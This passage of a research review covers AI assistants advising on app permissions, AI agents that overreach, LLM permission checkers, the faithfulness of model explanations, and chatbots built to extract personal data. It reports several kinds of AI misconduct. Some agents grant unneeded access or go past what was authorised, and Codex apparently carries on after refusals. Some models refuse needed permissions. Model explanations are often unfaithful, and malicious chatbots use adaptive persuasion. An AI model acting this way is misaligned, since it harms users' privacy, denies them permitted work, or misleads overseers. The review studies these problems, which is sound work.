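Small studies like these tend to produce large effects, so an average over many studies is more useful. Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, reviewed 78 papers and could combine the results of 54. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, so people who got a nudge differed on average from people who didn't by about a third of the usual spread between individuals. Results varied widely between studies, and they found no evidence that information, defaults, presentation or incentives worked better than one another. Nudges to share more worked better than nudges to share less, so the average overstates the effect of the kind of nudge a cautious assistant would use.

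The review covered only peer-reviewed papers, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. If ten teams test a useless nudge and only the one with a lucky result publishes, the published evidence will suggest that the nudge works. This publication bias is central to a dispute over nudges in general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 455 estimates, from areas well beyond privacy, and put the average effect at about 0.45. Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04 to 0.11, with little evidence of any average effect.

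A September 2026 reanalysis, *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, also allows for p-hacking, in which researchers rework an analysis until the result is statistically significant. It estimates that nudge studies with null or negative results are published at about a twelfth of the rate of those with positive, significant results. The corrected average effect is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.43. That range includes no effect and extends nearly to the original estimate, so the reanalysis doesn't settle the dispute.

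To see what these numbers would mean for permissions, take the 16% of real pop-ups that people denied in the 2017 field study by Bonné and colleagues. A standard conversion turns an effect of *d* standard deviations into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × *d*)

The table applies each estimate to that 16%. It is an illustration, since nobody has tested these averages on permission pop-ups.

| Estimate | Average effect | Share of pop-ups denied after the nudge |
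|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all nudges | 0.45 | 30% |
| Ioannou and colleagues, privacy nudges | 0.32 | 25% |
| 2026 reanalysis, all nudges | 0.17 | 21% |
| Maier and colleagues, all nudges | 0.04 to 0.11 | 17% to 19% |

Results from government programs are closer to those in the lower rows of the table. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with the complete record of two large American nudge units, teams that test such measures for public agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' 126 trials, which involved 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication in the journals. An effect of 1.4 points is still worthwhile when a message costs almost nothing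 to send.

Security research has the same weakness. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) examined 431 statistical tests from 47 papers and found that studies with smaller samples reported more extreme effects. This pattern is expected if small studies without striking results go unpublished.

An AI's explanation could have a larger effect than these averages, because it is specific to the request and most of the older nudges were generic. But a change in a few decisions out of a hundred is a more realistic expectation for such an assistant than the permission study's 61%.

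### Rules that people write for an AI agent

Whether caution lasts matters more when an AI agent handles someone's email, travel and money, because the user can state a policy once and leave the agent to follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such policies protect people. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up the trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

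Participants first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. One group of 34 then approved or denied every action. An AI model had sorted the actions in advance for a second group of 44. It let eight harmless ones through and passed ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

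People who set their own rules chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic approval for 10. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the assistant asked about (67%), while people who decided about every action approved 96 of 238 (40%). The people with their own rules had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

| Unrequested action | Decided on every action | AI sorted the actions first | Wrote their own rules |
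|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

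The people who saw those requests were probably more permissive to begin with, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see them. But the gap remains even if we assume that the rule-writers would have refused every unrequested action their rules settled in advance. They would still have approved 133 of all 245 unrequested actions, or 54%, against 40%. Including the 15 actions that ran automatically under their rules, 60% of the unrequested actions went through.

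The rules didn't save much effort either. They cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total was 129 seconds against 142, a difference that chance could explain. All three groups felt similarly in control.

Participants also relaxed their stated caution in individual cases. Before the simulated day, rule-writers had answered "never" to questions matching 56 of the unrequested actions they were later asked to approve. They approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. The problem was clearest for private information, where 23 of 35 chose "ask me first". Neither of the two actions in that category was necessary, so "never" would have blocked nothing they needed.

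Yan could not establish why people approved so often. One likely reason is the wording. The early questions made it explicit that the user hadn't asked for the action. In one, the assistant wanted to look through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The prompt during the day read only "Read your recent bank transactions", so the user had to notice that the task didn't require it. Writing a rule may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. If the wording was the cause, an explanation that pointed out the mismatch ("you asked for a calendar update, and this isn't part of it") should lower approvals. The experiment didn't test this, because its prompts described the action without recommending a choice.

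Participants risked none of their own money or data, and the whole study, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes on average. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan extended recruitment only for the rule-writing group. But among the people recruited before the extension, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on everything, compared with 20 points fewer in the full sample.

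Denying a streaming app access to the microphone keeps it blocked until someone changes the setting, but a person who chooses "Ask me first" for an AI agent can still say yes each time it prompts them.

### When the requests keep coming

Software developers have dealt with agents' permission requests for longer than most people, and many say they pay less attention to them over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all began to look alike.

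These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably less flattering. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may well be reasonable. But some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

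In the survey, 62% of developers said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full control of the system. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to focus on requests that look dangerous, which would explain why Yan's participants let so many ordinary-looking ones through.

Refusals can also fail to last because of how agents work. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. An agent that carries on may have found a legitimate alternative, but someone who denies access to a password file usually doesn't want the agent to get the passwords another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well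 as a single action. They also warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. This is a problem for Wu and colleagues' proposal that assistants learn from people's past answers, since an assistant trained on approvals given out of fatigue would learn to approve.

### Warnings inside a chatbot

People disclose data to chatbots by typing it, so a nudge has to appear before they press send. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, built a copy of ChatGPT's interface for ten computer science students. When a message contained a name, address, phone number or similar detail, a panel opened beside it, flagged the detail and offered to remove it, blur it or replace it with a fake one. The students could also send the message unchanged.

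Each student did one set of realistic tasks, such as drafting emails and searching contracts, without the panel and a similar set with it a few days later. The researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information and sent most of it. With the panel, they masked or withheld most of it. Their behavior changed a lot, but the data belonged to invented people, and the session with the panel always came second, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose may have contributed.

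The panel also included short answers to questions about why such information matters, but only two students opened them, and only one read any part of them. The students responded to the warning and the easy remedy, almost always without reading the reasons. That fits the Carnegie Mellon results, where a count of accesses and a button were enough to move people toward stricter choices. It also suggests that an assistant's explanation has to be part of the recommendation itself, as it was in the permission study, because people won't go looking for it.

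The students answered the same privacy questions at the start and again at least a week after the session with the panel. Three mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves before the study, and all ten did afterward. Their ideas of what counts as sensitive barely changed. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more careful, and one said they now remove private details from messages before sending them. The researchers did not check what any of the students later typed into the real ChatGPT.

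## How often are the AI's advice and its stated reasons right?

An AI's advice about a permission request can be wrong, it can change when the same request comes up again, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. When a request is clear and a model only has to give advice, its recommendation is usually right. Models do much worse when they act as agents with a task to finish, or when the answer depends on information they don't have.

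### Clear requests

Groschupp and colleagues used a personalized GPT-4o to advise participants. They also ran six models on all 111 requests without any privacy statement. Every model allowed all six essential requests, but the models differed on the six sensitive ones, where the expected decision was to deny.

| Who decided | Sensitive requests denied (of 6) | Match with the majority of participants, all requests |
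|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 80% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5 | 84% |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 75% |
| Majority of participants | 4 | |

GPT-4o's one mistake was to let WhatsApp access someone's photos to delete the blurry ones. Mistral Medium 3 would have let Airbnb access the person's location once, for a trip three months away. Groschupp and colleagues think that a plausible-sounding purpose swayed the models that allowed such requests. How often a model matches users' choices is a poor test of its advice, since Grok 3 matched the majority more often than GPT-5 did but allowed half of the requests it should have denied.

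Six requests are too few to measure accuracy well. A model that gives the expected answer only 61% of the time would get all six right about once in 20 tries. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer tests use other kinds of requests.

### Agents that allow access to finish a task

An AI agent operating someone's phone has to respond to permission pop-ups that interrupt its work. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models handle them in 67 tasks across five apps, such as setting an alarm or joining a video meeting. The researchers inserted a realistic pop-up at the third step of each task. They labeled some permissions as necessary, like notifications for an alarm clock, and others as unnecessary, like microphone access so that the clock would obey voice commands. The right response to an unnecessary request was to deny it or leave it to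 the user. Three experts checked the labels without seeing the models' answers, and any two of them agreed on 96% of the requests.

The researchers then tried two additions to the agents' instructions. The short one told the agent to ask itself "does my current task actually require this?" The long one told it to identify the task and the permission, then judge whether the permission is strictly necessary, and deny it if not. The table gives the share of requests each model granted.

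| Model | Needed: original | Needed: short addition | Needed: long addition | Unneeded: original | Unneeded: short addition | Unneeded: long addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

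The short question worked well for Gemini and Qwen, which still granted nearly all the needed permissions and cut the unneeded ones by about two thirds. GPT-5 had been the most careful to begin with, and the same question made it refuse two thirds of the permissions its tasks needed. With the long instructions, all four models almost stopped granting unneeded permissions, but they also refused between 47% and 84% of the needed ones. Refusing a needed permission can stop an app from working, for example by preventing an alarm clock from sounding.

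GPT-5 had denied all six sensitive requests as an adviser, but it granted a quarter of the unneeded requests as an agent. The comparison is loose because the agent study counted requests for extra features as unneeded, such as a calendar app requesting access to contacts to show birthdays. Groschupp and colleagues would have called such requests discretionary.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that an agent's current task affects its judgment. The agents saw a pop-up in which the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The four models granted the request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task, although sharing playlists has even less to do with a calendar task. The app's name also mattered. In other calendar-task trials, the models granted 26 of 32 requests from the calendar app and none of 32 otherwise identical requests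 from a music app.

Agents also collect too much when no pop-up is involved. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests such as checking a bank balance, where an agent might also fetch the transaction history and card details. The agents fetched almost exactly what was needed when the request was precise, but used 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. *FORTIS* (2026) found over-privilege, meaning more access than the task requires, across model families even when no one was trying to trick the agents.

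Zhang and colleagues explain this with the costs of two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of access is needed, *m* the cost of withholding it when it is needed, and *u* the cost of granting it when it isn't. Withholding costs *p* × *m* on average and granting costs (1 − *p*) × *u*, so granting is the better choice when:

*p* > *u* ÷ (*m* + *u*)

If a failed task counts four times as much as an unneeded grant, the agent should grant anything with more than a 20% chance of being needed. If the unneeded grant counts four times as much, that threshold is 80%. Zhang and colleagues use this threshold to organize their results and don't claim that models calculate it. The idea does fit what happened to GPT-5, though. An instruction that only raises the threshold doesn't help the agent tell needed grants from unneeded ones, so it reduces both.

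### Rules that nobody stated

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can pass permission requests to a separate model that approves or blocks them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested these checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorized ones. None of the three blocked unauthorized actions at a reliably higher rate than authorized ones.

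Most of these errors came from missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved because nobody had said that only the user's own files could be deleted. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again, the checkers' approval rate for the out-of-scope actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The share of authorized actions they blocked also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%.

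Real users would gain less, because the benchmark leaves the limits vague on purpose and the added sentences came from its answer key. The finding still matters for phones. When Netflix asks for microphone access, the assistant needs to know how much this person values automatic volume, and it can't learn that from knowledge about apps.

Stating the rules didn't always stop Codex's checker from approving out-of-scope actions. The checker rates how well the user has authorized an action and, separately, how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its rationale included something like the action being small or reversible.

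Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that its checker matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the claim is easy to believe because people approve about 93% of Claude Code's prompts. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the checker missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's own test. The figure was 54% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, so the result depends heavily on which actions a test includes.

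### Whether the same request gets the same answer

Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times. It missed 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third, so any single estimate of how often such a checker errs has a wide margin of error.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, measured this instability on a larger scale. They invented a clinic with 105 documents and had models label each one with the kinds of staff or patients who may see it. A fixed program then applied the labels to 2,520 possible requests. Each model labeled the documents five times from identical instructions, and between 13 and 124 of the decisions changed from one run to another, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly released documents in 34 to 57 cases, depending on the run.

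That is at most about 5% of decisions. If phone advice were equally unstable, most people would rarely notice a change, and the changes would probably involve borderline requests. But someone who did notice would have good reason to doubt the explanations, which presumably were worded confidently both times.

Taking a majority vote over several runs did not reliably correct errors. Five individual runs of Claude Sonnet 5 produced between 46 and 64 wrongful disclosures each, and their majority vote produced 66. Voting removes random errors, but if a model tends to wrongly grant access to a certain kind of document, most of its runs will do so and the vote will repeat the error. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that changing the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output had little effect on how much data the model collected.

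An AI's answers can also change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test models' privacy judgments, recommends asking each question in several wordings and taking the majority answer. Unlike repeating the identical question, this could cancel out the effect of one unusual wording.

### When the advice follows a person's stated views

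If the AI lacks information about what a person wants, one solution is to ask them. Groschupp and colleagues compared two models with and without participants' privacy statements. The statements raised GPT-4o's match with individual decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. These average gains are modest, but the effect varied widely between participants. One participant's match rate rose by 55 percentage points and another's fell by 33.

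The statements also made both models stricter overall. The share of decisions in which the model allowed what the participant denied fell from 16.4% to 10.4% for GPT-4o and from 10.1% to 6.4% for Mistral. On sensitive requests, however, GPT-4o made fewer of these errors, while Mistral's doubled from 43 to 86 of 981 decisions (4.4% to 8.8%).

Without a statement, a model gives every participant the same answer. All 43 of Mistral's errors came from one such answer, which allowed Airbnb to access participants' location when 29% of them had refused. Once Mistral read the statements, it began allowing requests it had previously denied for everyone. For example, it let Facebook index the photo library of about one participant in six.

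A permissive statement is a good guide to requests like Netflix's, but it shouldn't count in favor of a request that serves no purpose. Groschupp and colleagues suggest detecting when personalization might do harm and using safer defaults in those cases. For example, an assistant could consult the statement only for discretionary requests. But it would first have to sort the requests correctly, which was the difficulty with Airbnb.

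Newer models don't seem much better at inferring what people will share. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine models predict how 1,000 real people had answered questions about sharing data with AI systems. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when it was given people's privacy attitudes and experience with AI, and 36.3% when it was given no information about them. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the 70% for allow or deny, but the gain from information about the person was similarly small.

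People's stated attitudes alone often predicted their choices less accurately than their experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox. Larger models and more reasoning barely improved the predictions. Frequent AI users were the hardest to predict, perhaps because the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share.

### Confidence and errors of caution

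A system that decides only the requests it is confident about needs a way to measure confidence. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. When the next token is the decision, its probability can serve as a confidence score, so a model that assigns 95% to "deny" has a confidence score of 95% for denying. Companies don't always release these probabilities, and Groschupp and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5.

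Tests with GPT-4o used various confidence thresholds for allowing and denying requests. In the setting strictest about allowing, the system allowed a request only at 100% confidence but denied one at 50%. It decided 64.3% of all requests and never allowed one that the participant had denied, but 30% of its decisions were denials of requests the participant had allowed.

The zero is less impressive than it looks. Participants denied about 56% of all requests, and GPT-4o would have allowed about 10 of those 56 points, so both denied roughly 45%. GPT-4o denied another 19% that participants had allowed:

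45% + 19% = 64%

This is the share of requests the system settled. Nearly all of these must therefore have been denials. It passed almost every "allow" to the user, so it would rarely allow the wrong thing by itself.

This system matched participants' decisions 70% of the time, compared with 56% for denying every request. But it refused more than four in ten of the requests that participants had allowed (19% of all requests, out of the 44% allowed). Some of those refusals were right, and participants who read GPT-4o's reasons for denying accepted them 61% of the time. An automatic system, however, would refuse before anyone had read the reasons. Because Android stops asking after two refusals, the user might never learn why a feature had disappeared.

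Few of the wrong denials would have stopped an app from doing its job. GPT-4o refused about 1% of the essential requests that participants had allowed. Other systems block more of what people need. In Thornton and colleagues' clinic, GPT-5.4 wrongly released the fewest documents (nine) but refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, and its misses fell from ten to one in 24. The improvement came entirely from cases where the new model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

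*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) tested models that assign permissions to workplace agents. After reviewers resolved their disagreements with the model, the remaining error was that it wrongly withheld access in 4.4% of cases. The paper predicts that such errors will disrupt people's work.

Giving the model examples of a user's own decisions may make it even more cautious. When Groschupp and colleagues gave it eight decisions from each participant, it was 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to allow what the participant had denied, but 7 to 8 points more likely to deny what they had allowed. Its overall agreement with participants fell by about a point.

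Confidence thresholds work only if the scores reflect uncertainty. GPT-4o tended to be more confident on requests where more participants had made the same decision as it did (a correlation of 0.51). For GPT-4.1, there was effectively no correlation (−0.02). Groschupp and colleagues point to research suggesting that output probabilities are a weaker guide to uncertainty in reasoning-focused models, but this explanation is doubtful because OpenAI doesn't sell GPT-4.1 as a reasoning model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1's scores were bunched near the top, so they could hardly separate contested requests from easy ones. They averaged 97 out of 100, compared with 86.5 for GPT-4o, and varied much less.

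GPT-4.1 therefore gave better verdicts on the sensitive requests, while GPT-4o gave more useful confidence scores. But even GPT-4o's scores only measure how much people generally agree about a request. An assistant often needs to know whether this particular user is an exception, and the scores can't show that.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. A reason can be true, relevant and well written without having influenced the decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws this distinction and cites earlier tests that found low faithfulness across models.

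Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model first answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation named the real criteria, the predictions should improve. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

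gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. Explanations are therefore informative, but even the best left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria.

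In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. It swerved when the men and women were swapped.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that common tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, partly because both the answer and the explanation can change when the same run is repeated. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since explanations that improve predictions by at most a third are useful but fall well short of a record of how the model decided.

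Nobody has tested whether the reasons an AI gives for its permission advice are the ones that produced it, but there is cause for doubt. In the permission study, GPT-4o wrote its decision before its reason, so the written reason can't have contributed to the decision. GPT-4o also advised every participant to deny Instagram the camera, so any explanation that attributed this advice to a participant's concern for privacy was plausible but almost certainly unfaithful.

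In the study of phone agents, the models' written reasoning often justified granting the playlist request by the need to finish the task or by what calendar apps generally do, without addressing the reason given in the pop-up. The researchers use this text only as illustration because it may not reflect how the models decided. Zhang and colleagues also found that requiring an agent to justify each planned step in writing did little to reduce the data it collected. Most of the reduction came from also requiring the agent to drop the steps it couldn't justify.

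An unfaithful reason, one that doesn't reflect why the AI gave its advice, can still be a good one for someone deciding about a single request. A search for a place to stay in three months doesn't depend on where the person is now, and that is true even if GPT-4o denied the location request because the word "location" tends to go with caution in its training. The unfaithfulness doesn't harm someone who checks the reason, but the experiments on explanations showed that people often don't check.

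A stated reason that isn't the real cause of the advice creates problems when people use it to predict or correct the assistant. Suppose the assistant advises denying Netflix microphone access and explains that the volume buttons do the same job. The user may conclude that it will allow microphone features that buttons can't replace, and let it answer such requests alone. If it actually denies the microphone to streaming apps in general, the user has delegated those decisions based on a misunderstanding of how it will make them. Telling it that they dislike reaching for the buttons may not change its advice.

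A developer could check for this much as Mayne and colleagues did, by describing the same request on a device without volume buttons. If the assistant still says "deny", the buttons probably weren't the reason.

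## Can the same kind of explanation persuade people to share more?

Explanations can also persuade people to share more. App makers have long attached reasons to their permission requests, and in experiments those reasons raise approval. More recently, researchers have built chatbots that get people to reveal personal information, and have written explanations that keep people trusting wrong answers. An assistant's stated reasons can therefore mislead users because somebody wants them to share, as well as because models describe their own decisions poorly.

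### The reasons app makers give

In this research, a rationale is the reason an app maker gives for a request. The studies below tested short, fixed rationales written by people, not arguments generated by a language model.

For *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) made clickable copies of 30 real apps and recruited 473 people in the United States to use them. Each person tried four apps with a goal in mind, such as holding a conference call with colleagues. The app requested permission either as soon as it opened or when the person reached the feature that needed it. In half the cases, one standard sentence before the request named the permission and what the app would use it for.

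People granted 74% of requests that came when the app opened without a rationale, and 92% of those that came at the right moment with one. The odds ratio was 2.73 for the rationale and 1.48 for the timing. Applied to the 74%, these give about 89% for a rationale alone and 81% for good timing alone. Elbitar and colleagues write that a rationale made approval "173% more likely", but that is the increase in the odds. By the estimate above, a rationale alone raised the share of requests granted by about a fifth.

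When participants were asked afterwards what the rationale had said, 49% of their answers were correct and 45% were unrelated. The rationales worked just as well among people who remembered at least one of them, so inattention doesn't explain the effect. The study also found that 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the rationale, which was supposed to come from the app's developer.

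The 74% starting point is high because participants had a task to finish and none of their own data at stake. But explanations are also associated with higher approval on people's own phones. In the 2017 field study by Bonné and colleagues, people denied requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one.

### Which words work

In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested the wording of rationales for app permission requests. They took apart hundreds of rationales from popular Android apps, recombined the pieces into 320 versions, and showed four of them to each of 960 people, who allowed or denied each request. The starting point was a vague sentence such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." The table shows how changes to that sentence affected approval, using percentages for a typical participant converted from the published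 odds ratios.

| Change to the vague sentence | Odds ratio | Share who allow | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64% | |
| Promise that no personal data leaves the phone | 1.43 | 72% | Yes |
| Reminder that the choice can be changed at any time | 1.28 | 69% | Yes |
| Specific feature that needs the permission | 1.12 | 66% | No |
| Mention of a privacy policy on the website | 1.07 | 65% | No |
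| Polite request ("We would like...") | 0.71 | 56% | Yes |

The promise worked best, and participants had no way to check it. The reminder is true on any modern phone, but it describes the phone's settings and gives no reason to trust the app. Only one change explained what the permission was for, and it had no clear effect on people's decisions. It made them feel better informed, as did mentioning a privacy policy they couldn't open.

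A 2014 experiment suggests the same thing. Xu's class slides *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528* outline the study, which involved about 700 smartphone users and the optional explanations that developers can add to iPhone pop-ups. Elbitar and colleagues cite it as evidence that almost any explanation raises approval, even a meaningless one. App makers' explanations therefore work largely as nudges, since replacing good reasons with empty ones still raises approval. A specific reason may still have a small effect that the 2025 experiment was too small to detect.

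The same researchers recommend these phrases to honest developers, because people who read them feel better informed or more in control. They also warn that malicious developers could use them, and suggest that app stores check the promises.

Real websites show a similar pattern. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared the rationales on 2,675 web pages with Chrome's records of how visitors answered the browser's permission prompts. After adjusting for the kind of permission and other features of the text, approval rates were 11 percentage points higher when the rationale included a reassurance about data, and 6 points higher when it reminded visitors that they could change their choice. Pages with an upbeat rationale had approval rates 18 points higher than pages with none. The difference was 41 points when the page dimmed everything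 else to draw attention to the request before or during the prompt.

These differences are weaker evidence than the experiments because the websites chose their own wording. A video-calling site, for example, obviously needs the camera and is also likely to have a good explanation for the request. Before the adjustment, visitors approved 12.5% of requests on pages with a neutral rationale and 15.1% on pages without one, so the apparent benefit of neutral wording depends on the statistical model. The finding that warning visitors about what they would lose lowers approval by 20 points comes from only five pages.

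On the websites, approval was 9 points lower when a page mentioned an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location. The argument against giving a streaming app the microphone also relies on an alternative, the volume buttons. An assistant could push people toward allowing the request, without saying anything false, by not mentioning the buttons.

### Reasons that come before the decision

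These results seem to conflict with the permission study, where people who had denied a request agreed with advice to allow it only 27% of the time. The most likely explanation is that people saw the app makers' reasons before answering but saw GPT-4o's after refusing. The website data fit this explanation, since rationales shown before or during a prompt were associated with larger increases in approval than rationales shown after a refusal. With the dimmed-page design, approval was 41 points higher when the rationale came beforehand but only 8 points higher when it came afterwards, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

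The 27% measures how well people stick to a refusal they have already made. On a real phone, an assistant would usually give its advice before the person answers the pop-up. If first impressions are easier to shape than refusals are to reverse, the 27% understates how far an assistant could move people toward sharing.

### Chatbots that collect personal information

Unlike a fixed sentence, a chatbot can respond to hesitation. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three freely available models with four sets of instructions. The first set told the model only to chat. The second told it to ask openly for personal information, and the third to help the user first and then ask. The fourth added sympathy and reassurance. Participants thought the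 study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned its real purpose at the end.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal. The researchers also offered some people a more personalized chat if they entered their details in an optional form, but only 24% filled in anything. A form is easier to skip than a question in the middle of a conversation, which is probably much of the reason chatbots collect so much personal information.

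The two blunter approaches collected the most information, but people rated those chatbots as riskier and more often gave them false or incomplete answers. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details, either by comparing their answers with their profiles on the recruitment site or by spotting obvious inventions. In 33 of these cases the person had talked to one of the blunter chatbots, and in four to the sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbot collected less, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and seldom lied to it. It might be the best choice for someone who wants accurate data and no complaints.

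Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, went further by having a chatbot try to find out a specific kind of information, such as financial details. They ran the study in November 2024 with 84 people in China, mostly students, who each had nine conversations about their studies, work or daily life. The chatbot gave real help while steering the conversation toward that information. In the most elaborate version, it judged from the person's replies how willing they were to share, adjusted its approach, and reworded its messages to seem less intrusive.

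Chatbots that used such persuasion obtained the targeted kind of information in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for a chatbot that had the same goal but no persuasion strategy. The adaptive version succeeded in 73.3%. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues give the comparison chatbot's rate as 32.7% without explaining the difference, so the adaptive version succeeded 2.2 to 3.6 times as often, depending on which figure is used. If the 84 people were spread evenly over the 14 versions of the experiment, each version had only six. The ranking of individual approaches is therefore unreliable, though the overall effect of persuasion is large. The researchers also didn't check whether the information people disclosed was true.

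The participants' ratings show why people would find this hard to resist. They trusted the adaptive chatbot no less than the comparison chatbot, and they trusted it more when it was collecting any private information it could get. One participant believed it was asking questions to help better, and another found it hard to refuse because it was so enthusiastic. A stated need for the data had the same effect here as a rationale does in an app.

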